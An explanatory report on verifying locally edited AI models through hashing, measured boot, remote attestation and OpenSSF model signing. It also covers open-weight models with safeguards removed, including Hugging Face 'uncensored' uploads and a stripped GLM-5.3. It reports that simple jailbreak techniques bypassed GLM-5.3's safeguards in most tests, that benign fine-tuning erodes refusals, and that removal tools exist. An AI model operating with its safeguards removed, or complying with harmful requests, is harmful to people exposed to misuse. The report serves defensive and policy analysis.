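# Verifying the integrity and safeguards of locally modified AI models through attestation

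## Edited models, safeguards and the basics of attestation

In computer security, attestation lets a machine give a remote party evidence of what software it is running, which that party can check without trusting the machine's operator. Engineers built it for servers, phones and network equipment. An AI model that someone has edited on their own hardware is a harder case, because people mostly want to know how the model behaves, and a machine can far more easily prove which files it loaded.

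Suppose a hospital downloads a language model and trains it further on its own server to draft discharge letters. The developer had trained the original to refuse some requests, such as requests for help in hurting people. The hospital's regulator asks whether the edited model still refuses everything the original refused, and the hospital says it does. The regulator would like better evidence than the hospital's word, but it has no copy of the edited model and no login on the server. The hospital has good reasons not to hand over either, because it trained the model on patients' letters.

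### What editing does to a model

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, which are numbers set during training and stored in ordinary files. A model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up about 16 gigabytes. If the developer lets anyone download the files, the model is called open-weight. Anyone who has the files can change them.

Fine-tuning continues the training on new examples and, in its full form, adjusts every weight. A less demanding method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the usual version of this method, the adapter for a weight matrix W consists of two thin matrices, B and A, and the model uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. At a rank of 16, B and A together hold about 131,000, less than one per cent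 as many. The hospital might also quantise the model, storing each weight at lower precision. At 4 bits per weight, the 16 gigabytes shrink to about 4 and the model fits on a cheaper machine.

The developer's refusal training builds a safeguard into the model's weights. Many deployed systems add guardrails around the model, such as a filter that screens prompts and answers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such tools trivial to disable, because anyone who holds the weights can run them without the filter. A safeguard in the weights can't be removed this way, but ordinary editing of the model can weaken it unintentionally.

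Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, measured how often fine-tuning on harmless data makes models comply with more harmful requests. They fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets, repeating the runs with different random seeds, to produce 138 edited models. They gave each one 288 harmful requests and had two other language models grade the answers. In 84 of the 138, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 0.7% of the requests before editing. It complied with 34% to 59% after LoRA training on instruction-following data, and with 54% to 84% after full fine-tuning on similar data.

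None of the models that Cao and colleagues trained on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, crossed the ten-point line. But *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a fine-tuning method that preserves refusals, reports that standard LoRA training on MedQA substantially degraded them in the same Llama model. The results conflict for the same model, dataset and method, so the cause presumably lies in details such as the length of training. Among finished medical models, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found a consistent safety gain in one family, UltraMedical, and losses in three others, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe. It argues that safety evaluation should be a mandatory part of developing medical models.

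Even with a full account of the editing, the regulator could not tell how the edited model behaves. Cao and colleagues found that runs with the same model and data but different random seeds could end up 26 points apart in harmful compliance, although the median gap was 5. Inspecting the model's internal activations could also mislead. The researchers fitted a simple classifier to each original model's activations, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and applied it unchanged to the edited versions. At the last word-piece of the request, it still separated the two almost perfectly in all 138 edited models, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests, so an inspector who checked only that position would have passed them all. The separation shrank only at a later position, just before the answer begins, roughly in step with the loss of refusals.

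### Four separate questions

The regulator's one question therefore contains several, and evidence that settles one of them can leave the rest open:

1. Are these the published files?
2. What has changed, and who changed it?
3. Does the changed model behave safely?
4. Is the checked model the one now running?

The hospital could keep an exact copy of the published files on disk but serve a different model to its doctors. It could keep an accurate record of every training step and still have a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests. It could also submit one model for a safety test, pass, and then load another. None of this requires bad faith. A technician might install last month's version by mistake, leaving the hospital with a model other than the one that passed.

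### Hashes and signatures

A hash function, written H, turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint of fixed length. The most common choice, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the developer publishes the hashes of its weight files, the hospital can tell whether its copies are the published files by hashing them and comparing the results.

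Hashes are less useful for edited models. Full fine-tuning and quantisation both change the file, but the new hash doesn't show how much. From the hash alone, a verifier can't tell whether a model has had one harmless training step or been stripped of every refusal. An adapter changes the model's behaviour through a small extra file, while the original files and their hashes stay the same. A verifier therefore has to know the hash of everything that goes into the running model, including any adapter and guardrail settings.

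A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key signed a specific file. The signer computes the signature from the file's hash and the secret key, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check it. The check fails if even one bit of the file has changed since signing. The signer may still have been careless or wrong about what the file does.

### Secure boot and measured boot

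Hashes and signatures concern files, but the regulator also cares what the server does with those files. A computer starts in stages. Firmware built into the machine starts a bootloader, which starts the operating system's kernel, which starts everything else, including the program that serves the model. Tampering at an early stage can falsify what later stages report, so any trustworthy account of the machine has to begin with the first stage.

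Secure boot blocks unapproved software. The US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) sets out the procedure for modern PCs and servers. Before a program runs, the firmware checks it against a deny list of hashes and certificates and blocks it if it matches. Otherwise, the firmware checks an allow list and runs the program only if it matches. An organisation can replace the factory entries in these lists with its own. Secure boot also acts only on the machine itself and cannot prove its state to an outsider. The manual describes BlackLotus, malware that left machines indicating that secure boot was active and enforcing when the lists had stopped working from the bootloader stage on.

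Measured boot blocks nothing and keeps a record. Each stage hashes the next one before starting it and sends the hash to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that holds a small set of protected registers. An earlier fact sheet, NSA's *Boot Security Modes and Recommendations* (2019), describes the TPM as a passive observer: malware can still run, but it leaves a trace. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a register. It can only extend the register, by this rule, in which || means joining two values end to end:

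new register = H(old register || H(component))

The table shows three boot stages with invented four-digit hashes. On the left the machine starts normally, and on the right someone has altered the bootloader.

| Stage | Component hash, normal | Register, normal | Component hash, altered | Register, altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power on | – | 0000 | – | 0000 |
| Firmware | 3f1a | H(0000 3f1a) = 9c42 | 3f1a | H(0000 3f1a) = 9c42 |
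| Bootloader | b77e | H(9c42 b77e) = 51d0 | 08c3 | H(9c42 08c3) = e6a9 |
| Kernel | 6d25 | H(51d0 6d25) = a8f4 | 6d25 | H(e6a9 6d25) = 170b |

The kernel is the same file in both runs, but the register ends at a8f4 in one and 170b in the other. The firmware measured the altered bootloader before running it, so the bootloader cannot undo that measurement. It could return the register to a8f4 only by finding an input with exactly the right hash, which no computer can do with real 256-bit hashes. The final value also depends on the order in which the components are measured.

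The final value shows that something changed but not what, so the machine also keeps a log of the individual hashes. The log is unsigned, but anyone can check it by replaying the hashes through the update rule and comparing the result with the value in the register.

The chain can continue past the kernel. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the general attestation framework from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. It notes that a kernel can in turn measure an application. By the same logic, the program that serves the hospital's model could hash the weights and the adapter before loading them. No earlier code exists to measure the code that takes the first measurement, so the verifier must trust it. If someone has subverted that code, every later entry in the chain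 is worthless.

### Remote attestation, step by step

Measured boot leaves its record on the hospital's own server. Remote attestation sends that record to the regulator in a form the hospital cannot rewrite. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay), another IETF document, details this exchange for routers and similar equipment. In the hospital's case, it works as follows.

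1. The verifier, acting for the regulator, generates a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the server with a request for certain registers.
2. The server gathers its measurements. Most of them already exist, since each boot stage recorded the next as the machine started. The server adds the log.
3. The TPM packs the register values and the nonce together and signs the package with a key that never leaves the chip.
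4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, replays the log, and compares the hashes in it with its reference values, the hashes it expects to see. These come from someone it trusts, such as the manufacturer.
5. The verifier decides. A bad signature, the wrong nonce, a log that does not reproduce the registers, an important hash that does not match or an answer that arrives too late is each a reason not to trust the machine.

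The nonce stops the hospital from replaying an answer recorded when its machine was still in an acceptable state. The hospital could still pass the challenge to a second, clean machine and return that machine's answer. Fedorkow and colleagues guard against this with two certificates from the manufacturer, one for the key that identifies the device and one for the key that signs measurements. Both carry the same serial number, so the verifier can tell that the answer came from the intended machine.

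However, the nonce proves only that the signature is recent. If the server hashed its weights at 8 a.m. and the regulator's challenge arrives at noon, the regulator receives a noon signature on an 8 a.m. hash. Birkholz and colleagues warn of this gap in general terms, and Fedorkow and colleagues leave continuous checking of a running system out of scope. A plain measured-boot attestation is therefore only partial evidence that the checked model is the one now running, because an administrator with full rights could change the model in memory after the measurement.

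A trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, narrows that gap. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, lists what a TEE should provide: memory that even the operating system's kernel cannot read, no debugging tools that could watch or alter the program, and a signed statement of the code inside. Large models run mainly on graphics processors, which are physically separate from the main chip. Either the graphics processor has protections of its own, as Nvidia's H100 does, or the designer has to extend the main processor's TEE to cover it. If the code in the TEE fetches the model's weights from disk after launch, a statement about the code alone does not cover them, so the code has to measure them as they arrive.

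The hardware has to do the signing because the person asking for proof may not trust whoever runs the machine. In the talk *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, Mike Bursell, the director of an industry consortium, imagines asking a colleague to run a program inside a TEE because he does not trust the colleague to leave it alone. The colleague's assurance that he has done so is worth nothing, since Bursell already distrusts him. A signature from the chip, made with a key that traces back to the chip's maker, does not depend on the colleague's honesty.

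The word "attestation" also has a looser use. *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a guide from the American research institute RAND, applies it to assurances about a model's performance, fairness or robustness. The guide also mentions companies that use attestations to document approved uses and meet reporting duties. A signed form from the hospital's compliance office would count as attestation in this sense, but the regulator would still be relying on the hospital's own claim.

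### Who vouches for whom

RFC 9334 names the parties in attestation. The attester, which much of the research literature calls the prover, is the machine that produces evidence, here the hospital's server. The verifier judges the evidence, and the relying party acts on that judgement. Here the relying party is the regulator, which might run the verifier itself or leave that to a testing laboratory. An endorser, usually the chip maker, vouches that the hardware measures and signs correctly. A reference value provider supplies the expected hashes.

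The publisher of unmodified software can easily fill that last role because it knows the hash of what it shipped. Almost no one can fill it for the hospital's model, because the edited weights exist on one server and the original developer has never seen them. Only the party under examination can currently supply their hash. An outsider could supply one after testing the model, or could approve the editing process instead of the edited model. The second option is a step towards property attestation, which aims to show that a model has a stated property without matching it to one known file.

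Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to route evidence. In the passport pattern, the hospital sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result, and shows that result to whoever asks. The regulator, an insurer and a partner clinic could all accept the same result, and each would need to trust only the verifier. However, the result can become outdated, because it describes the server as it was on the day of issue. In the background-check pattern, the hospital sends its evidence to the regulator, which forwards it to the verifier and gets a judgement back. The regulator can demand new evidence each time, but it needs a verifier that is available whenever it asks, and it may see details of the hospital's systems that the hospital would prefer to show only to the verifier.

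Most working attestation serves owners who want to check their own machines. Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation* describes this arrangement in Azure data centres, where a server that fails the check cannot communicate with the rest of the fleet until staff have investigated it. Microsoft is the owner, verifier and relying party, and everyone involved wants tampering to be detected. Fedorkow and colleagues assume something similar for routers. They tell the owner to protect the device physically and make the owner responsible for deciding whether the right software is installed.

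The hospital's regulator cannot rely on the owner in that way, because the owner is the party it is checking. RFC 9334 allows for such cases, including a manufacturer that wants to keep a machine-learning model secret from attackers, "potentially the customer themselves". It also notes that the owner of a device must often be unable to extract or alter the signing keys inside. Free-software campaigners have long objected to hardware that keeps secrets from the person who bought it. But without that secrecy the scheme would be useless to the regulator, because a hospital that could read the key out of its own server could sign any hash it liked. The hospital also keeps the server in its own building and has unlimited time to tamper with it, so the regulator has to consider physical attacks on the chip.

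## Open-weight models with their safeguards removed

The hospital wants to keep its model's refusals, and its regulator worries that the model may lose them by accident. Other people deliberately remove the refusals from open-weight models, and many publish the results on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. In July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored", which signal that someone has removed the safeguards. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported the figure in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that...* for the AI news site Transformer.

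By September the site held more than 3 million models, so the tagged ones made up roughly 0.2%. Uploaders choose the tags themselves, so the count is rough. It leaves out stripped models that nobody tagged and models that lost their refusals without their editors noticing. It may also include the same model several times, since uploaders often post one set of weights at several levels of quantisation.

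### What the hub allows

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. As Stokel-Walker points out, someone who removes a model's safeguards may not have designed it for any of those things. The rule depends on the uploader's purpose, which a moderator can't determine from the weights and has to infer, largely from what the uploader has written on the model's page.

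In early October Hugging Face took down an edited version of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The uploader had explicitly marketed this version for offensive cyber operations. The same uploader's other models without safeguards stayed up, including another edit of GLM-5.3 that users can download after accepting some conditions. The uploader claims it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. The wording of the page can't fully explain the removal, because a different developer's edit of GLM-5.3 stayed up even though its description also said it was built for offensive cybersecurity. Its creators claim they tested it by having it produce working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it removed one model and left others.

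On 3 September 2026 the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promises that the site will remain open to models from every developer and says Nvidia's engineers can help improve safety and model evaluation, among other things. He doesn't mention models with their safeguards removed. Stokel-Walker thinks the deal makes the uneven enforcement more of an issue, which seems right, since Nvidia can afford to test far more uploads than a small company can.

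### GLM-5.3 with and without its safeguards

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In August the company announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls, and meanwhile gave access only to selected security partners. It then released all 320 billion weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone change and redistribute them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with the practice of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Z.ai cannot reimpose its restrictions because it does not control the copies people have downloaded.

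A month later, a team at Anthropic published a study of the model, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). It covers what GLM-5.3 can do and whether its safeguards stop an attacker from using it. Stokel-Walker reports that the model succeeded in 12% of its attempts to develop exploits for known vulnerabilities in web browsers. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, for example to get into the machine of someone visiting a web page. Even a 12% success rate can be useful to an attacker, who can run the model again and keep whatever works. But browser makers usually patch a flaw soon after they learn of it, so an exploit for a known one mostly threatens people who haven't updated.

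In simulated tests, simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude, Anthropic's own model, with its safeguards in place. When the researchers removed GLM-5.3's safety restrictions altogether, it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests.

The compliance result measures whether a model will attempt a task, while the exploit result measures how capable it is. Removing refusals makes a model attempt more tasks, but there is no reason to think it makes the model better at them. For GLM-5.3, the increase in compliance may also have been modest, because an attacker could already get past the original safeguards most of the time. Removing safeguards would matter more for a model whose safeguards were harder to bypass.

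Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in this comparison, but others reached similar conclusions about the model's capabilities. Fasano and colleagues cite a 17 September assessment by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In tests by the security research firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage simulated attacks at least once. That was the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), although GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. There is less evidence about its safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) described the predecessor's performance on safeguards and security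 as mixed.

The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Anyone who removes the safeguards from a leading open-weight model therefore gets hacking abilities that only closed models had about half a year earlier.

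Running such a model still takes powerful hardware. GLM-5.3 occupies about 640 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 160 at 4 bits, and even the smaller figure is several times the memory of an ordinary laptop. A criminal group could rent or buy a suitable server without much trouble, but a bored teenager would probably have to settle for a smaller and weaker model.

### Refusals lost by accident

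People who edit a model can unintentionally make it answer nearly everything. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that training on ordinary instruction-following data made Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with more harmful requests. Cao and colleagues found the same weakness in most of the models they edited.

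Their worst-case model complied with harmful requests almost as often as the stripped GLM-5.3 would if its uploader's claimed refusal rate is accurate. The two rates come from different models and different sets of requests, so their closeness is partly coincidence. Even so, a regulator could not tell from the test results alone which editor had removed the refusals on purpose.

Intent does affect what an editor will do about the problem. The hospital would presumably test its model, find the loss and repair it, or use a method like the one in *RefusalGuard*, which tries to preserve refusals during training but helps only people who choose to use it.

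### Safeguards meant to survive editing

Developers who release weights want safeguards that hold even when someone later tries to remove them, a property researchers call tamper resistance. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) tried to achieve this by simulating hostile fine-tuning during training. At each stage, they let a simulated attacker fine-tune a copy of the model, then adjusted the original so that the attack would recover less of the harmful behaviour. They reported safeguards that withstood hundreds of steps of later fine-tuning.

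Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that small changes to the test, some as minor as a different random seed, could make a seemingly durable defence fail. A developer can test a defence against only some of the ways people might later train the model, and it may fail against others. This makes a claim of tamper resistance hard for a regulator to verify, even with full access to the weights.

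Developers can also keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dual-use biology from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word-pieces) of text related to biological threats, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, a model could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for instance through a search tool.

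Filtering training data works differently from training a model to refuse. A model trained on filtered data might try to answer a dangerous question and get it wrong, so a test that counts only refusals would score it badly. Filtering suits some subjects better than others. A model can be useful to most people without knowing much about pathogens, but the knowledge that lets a model find a flaw in a program is the same whether the user wants to fix the flaw or exploit it. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find such flaws, and a developer who wants to sell a model to defenders can't leave that skill out.

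### Why people edit models, and who objects

The case for allowing edits starts with ordinary uses. The hospital edits its model on its own server because its patients' letters are private. A clinic whose patients speak a language the original model handles badly has to train the model further. Huang argues on commercial grounds that open models let businesses, universities and public institutions build on advanced systems without training each one from scratch, and match the model to the job. None of these editors needs to remove the model's refusals, and most would be alarmed to find them missing.

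Some people need fewer refusals because models sometimes turn down harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Security staff run into this constantly. An analyst who asks how a piece of ransomware spreads may be trying to contain it. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safety training, calls that training "censorship" and told Stokel-Walker that removing it "turns a model into an answering machine". *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese reporter's Chinese-language summary of the Transformer article, adds Weidmann's claim that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Nobody has published figures that would confirm this, and Weidmann is not neutral. But Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey who criticises the free distribution of models with their safeguards removed, accepts that they help professionals investigate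 vulnerabilities. Fasano and colleagues likewise say that GLM-5.3's abilities can benefit defenders.

Woodward objects to the scale of the collection on Hugging Face, which he calls "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but a public download also helps people who lack the skill or patience to do so. George Kurtz, the chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, warns that anyone, whatever their intent, can now get near-frontier abilities "with no guardrails". Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the possible benefits of models without safeguards don't outweigh the risks, and notes that nobody can control a model after its release. Even if Hugging Face deletes a model's page, people can keep the copies they have already downloaded.

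In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that no single task holds cybercrime back, and that the larger change would come from AI agents that criminals run privately and use across many tasks, from breaking into a network to moving through it. A company that serves a closed model can watch for this kind of use and cut off the customer, but no company is in a position to do so when criminals run the model on their own machines.

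How much a hub adds to the danger by hosting stripped models depends on how hard it is for people who would misuse them to remove the safeguards themselves. If they can do it easily, deleting the public copies mostly inconveniences researchers. A column in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, goes further and calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It advises governments to focus less on guardrails and export bans, and more on securing their own systems and those of companies. Better defences are worth having either way, but they will take years. In the meantime, even a modest obstacle could reduce the number of attackers, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. The figures for GLM-5.3 come from controlled tests and do not show how often criminals use stripped models.

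Andrew Arditi, whose research helped lay the scientific foundations for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He said he wants a middle course between models that only the developer controls and models with almost no restrictions, with researchers looking for ways to customise a model without removing all its safeguards. The security analyst could then have a model that discusses ransomware but still refuses to help a stalker. This would meet most of the legitimate demand, but outsiders would need a way to tell whether an edit had removed some of a model's safeguards or all of them.

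### What attestation could say about a stripped model

The kind of attestation described so far can't distinguish a model with its safeguards removed from one like the hospital's. Someone who removes the safeguards can hash the new weights, publish the hash and digitally sign the files, as a careful editor would. They can also load the model on a server with measured boot and a TEE, and the hardware will correctly report that the server is running the signed files. The table compares the results for the two models, assuming each editor publishes the hash and signs the files.

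| Check | Hospital's model | Stripped model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do the weights match the original developer's hash? | No | No |
| Do they match the editor's own hash? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the editor's signature valid? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the server report that it loaded these files? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the model still refuse harmful requests? | Not shown | Not shown |

A verifier could apply the first row as a strict policy and accept only the developer's own files. That would exclude every stripped copy, but also the hospital's model. A stripped model made with an adapter could still pass unless the verifier also checked everything else the server loaded. A list of forbidden hashes would work less well, because it can cover only models that someone has already found, and a model no longer matches the list after any further edit.

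A signature links a model to a key. If a regulator knows that the key belongs to a hospital, it knows whom to hold responsible if the model's refusals turn out to have been removed. If the uploader is anonymous, the signature shows only that the same person signed this model and an earlier one.

To tell the two models apart, the regulator needs evidence of how they behave that comes from someone other than the person who modified them and is tied to the exact files on the server. The hospital has a reason to obtain this evidence, because a regulator or insurer can reject a model without it. A criminal who runs a model without safeguards on a private server can ignore the request because they have no regulator to satisfy.

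## Signed model weights

A test result or a record of edits helps the hospital's regulator only if it refers to the exact files on the hospital's server. Developers already have a standard, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), for attaching a name to a set of files. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry-backed group for open-source software security. Engineers from Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer led its development.

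### From files to a signature

A model usually arrives as a folder containing the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the word-pieces the model reads. Changing the configuration file or the tokenizer can alter the model's output even if the weights stay the same. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that covers the whole folder with one signature.

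1. The signer's software hashes every file in the folder. It can also split a very large file into portions and hash each one.
2. It lists the path of each file next to its hash. This list is the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest.
4. It writes the manifest, the signature and the material needed to check them to a separate small file, and leaves the model's own files as they were.
5. A user downloads the model and the signature file, and checks the signature on the manifest.
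6. The user's software hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest. A single mismatch makes the check fail.

The developer could instead sign each file separately, but then someone could combine new weights with an old tokenizer and every signature would still be valid. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends OMS and gives this kind of mismatch between files as a reason to sign one manifest. It favors a separate signature file because the same method then works for every model format, including future ones.

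### Whose key

OMS lets the signer choose what kind of key to use. A company can use certificates from its own internal system, a certificate it issued to itself, or a plain pair of keys. With each of these, the signer must protect a private key, possibly for years, because anyone who steals it can sign malicious models in the owner's name.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the open-source signing service lets people sign models without keeping a long-lived secret. The signer logs in through an identity provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links this login to a signing key and stays valid only long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Because the log shows that the signature was made while the certificate was valid, users can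 still check the signature years after the certificate expires.

The log can also expose misuse. If a rogue employee signs a model in the company's name, the entry is public, so the company can find it by checking the log. Red Hat's *Model Transparency*, the documentation for the software company's version of the signing tool, advises signers to watch the log for entries under their own identity. It describes an automatic monitor as still in development.

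A user also has to know whose signature to expect. With Sigstore, the user specifies the expected identity and login provider when running the check. Otherwise, an attacker could replace the model, sign the replacement from their own account and pass the check. According to Red Hat's documentation, users must configure verification themselves because it has no sensible defaults.

### Three files and an adapter

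Suppose the developer of the hospital's model publishes three files and signs them. The hospital downloads them, trains an adapter and saves it in the same folder. The hashes here are invented and shortened to four digits.

| File | Developer's manifest | Hospital's folder | Hospital's new manifest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| config.json | 4be1 | 4be1 | 4be1 |
| tokenizer.json | 90d7 | 90d7 | 90d7 |
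| model.safetensors | c35a | c35a | c35a |
| adapter.safetensors | not listed | 7f02 | 7f02 |

If the hospital now checks the folder against the developer's signature, the check fails because the manifest doesn't list the adapter. The hospital can avoid this by using an option to ignore unlisted files, which was added in version 1.1.0 of the signing tool, according to Sigstore's *Releases*. The check then passes without examining the adapter. Version 1.1.0 also records which files the signer chose to leave out, so that verification can skip them automatically. A developer who expects customers to add adapters could exclude a folder for them in advance.

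Ignoring unlisted files is convenient but risky. If an intruder puts an adapter in the folder and the server loads it, the model may behave quite differently, but the tool still reports success. The hospital can fix this by signing a new manifest that lists all four files. The next table shows the results after it signs its finished model.

| Event | Developer's signature, default check | Developer's signature, unlisted files ignored | Hospital's signature |
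| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital adds an adapter | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Someone later swaps the adapter | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Hospital fine-tunes every weight instead | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Hospital quantises the model instead | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The developer's signature proves that whoever controls the developer's key approved those three files, and that they have not changed since. The hospital's signature proves the same for the hospital's key and its four files. A regulator can compare the two manifests and see that the hospital kept the original weights and added one file. This works only for adapters, because full fine-tuning or quantisation changes the weight file's hash, and nothing in the hospital's manifest then connects the new file to the developer's model.

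The hospital's signature adds a new file to the folder, as does any later test report or edit record. A contributor to the signing project, ralphbean (2025), proposed that the tool leave such files out of a model's signature by default, so that records can be added without invalidating the original signature.

### Is it just a hash with a name attached?

A hash posted on a web page is only as trustworthy as the page. An attacker who takes over the page can replace the model and the hash together, and users who compare the two will find that they match. An OMS signature covers little more than a list of hashes, but the attacker also needs the developer's key or login to sign a replacement. Otherwise, users who know which identity to expect will see the check fail.

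Naming the signer also makes someone responsible for the claim. The Coalition for Secure AI bases its whole approach on this responsibility. A signer makes a claim, users decide whether to trust the signer, and a signer whose claim proves false loses that trust.

A signature protects a model only between signing and checking. If an insider alters the model before the company signs it, the altered version will pass the check. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites an intern who sabotaged internal models at the Chinese technology company ByteDance. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and checking it again immediately before loading it into memory.

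A signature is not evidence of how a model behaves. The Coalition states that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and a model with its safeguards removed can still carry a valid signature. The format can hold a signed claim about a model's properties, such as a test score, but the signature shows only who made the claim.

### Who signs and who checks

Google (2023) aimed for machine-learning frameworks to sign models when saving them and verify them when loading them, and for hubs to put a badge on signed models. Three years later, some publishers sign their models and at least one large catalogue shows the badge, but automatic verification is still rare.

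Nvidia was the first large publisher to sign models routinely. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and the catalogue marks them as signed. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable release of the signing tools shortly afterwards, on 4 April 2025, and the written format followed in June.

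Because of a bug in version 1.0, when a model failed verification, the command-line tool could also report that the model had passed and return the success code. An automated system that relied on this code would have accepted a tampered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the package page for the October 2025 release, still labels the software as alpha. That release was the latest as of May 2026.

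IBM signs models in its Granite family through its own identity provider, but calls the feature experimental. Red Hat's version of the tool, which it offers as a preview, can also sign models stored as container images, the packages companies use to ship software to servers. Norway's national library, Nasjonalbiblioteket, signs its models without OMS. It supplies its own package of file hashes, and an outside certificate authority certifies the library's identity.

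OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype intended to make signing effortless on Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets. Model authors upload a model as usual, and the hub signs it with their Kaggle identity, checks the signature and displays the result. This would stop a stranger from passing off a model as Meta's, for example, if the hub controls who may sign for Meta. It would not detect changes made before the upload.

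Checking signatures is mostly left to the user. NIM, Nvidia's software for serving models, automatically compares downloaded files with checksums, which are short values computed from each file. Nvidia's *Model Signature Verification* describes a separate procedure for checking the signature. The user finds out which version of the model NIM uses, downloads that version with its signature and Nvidia's certificate, and runs the signing tool on the download. The tool checks this second copy of the model, and the user relies on NIM's checksums for the copy that NIM runs.

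The documentation's example is a Llama model, which Meta trained and Nvidia signed. The signature proves that Nvidia published this copy. To know that the weights are the ones Meta released, a user has to either trust Nvidia or compare the hashes with Meta's.

Programs for running models locally appear to check hashes at most. The 2024 feature request *SHA/SIG files to validate the integrity of downloaded models* asked for Jan, one such program, to compare downloads with a known hash. It mentions that Ollama, another, could already do this. This check catches a broken download, but it does not show who made the model.

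Hugging Face shows whether an upload's author signed it, using the signatures that programmers put on code changes. In the forum thread *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a user found that the same check could produce a different result on his own computer because he couldn't obtain some of the signers' public keys. A staff member replied that the site had no feature for finding them. The thread is undated, and the site may have changed since.

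The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that hubs do more by verifying signatures themselves and rejecting uploads with invalid signatures or with files missing from the manifest. Companies can also check models at the point of use. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that validates signed models on Kubernetes, software for running programs across many servers, but a company has to choose to install it.

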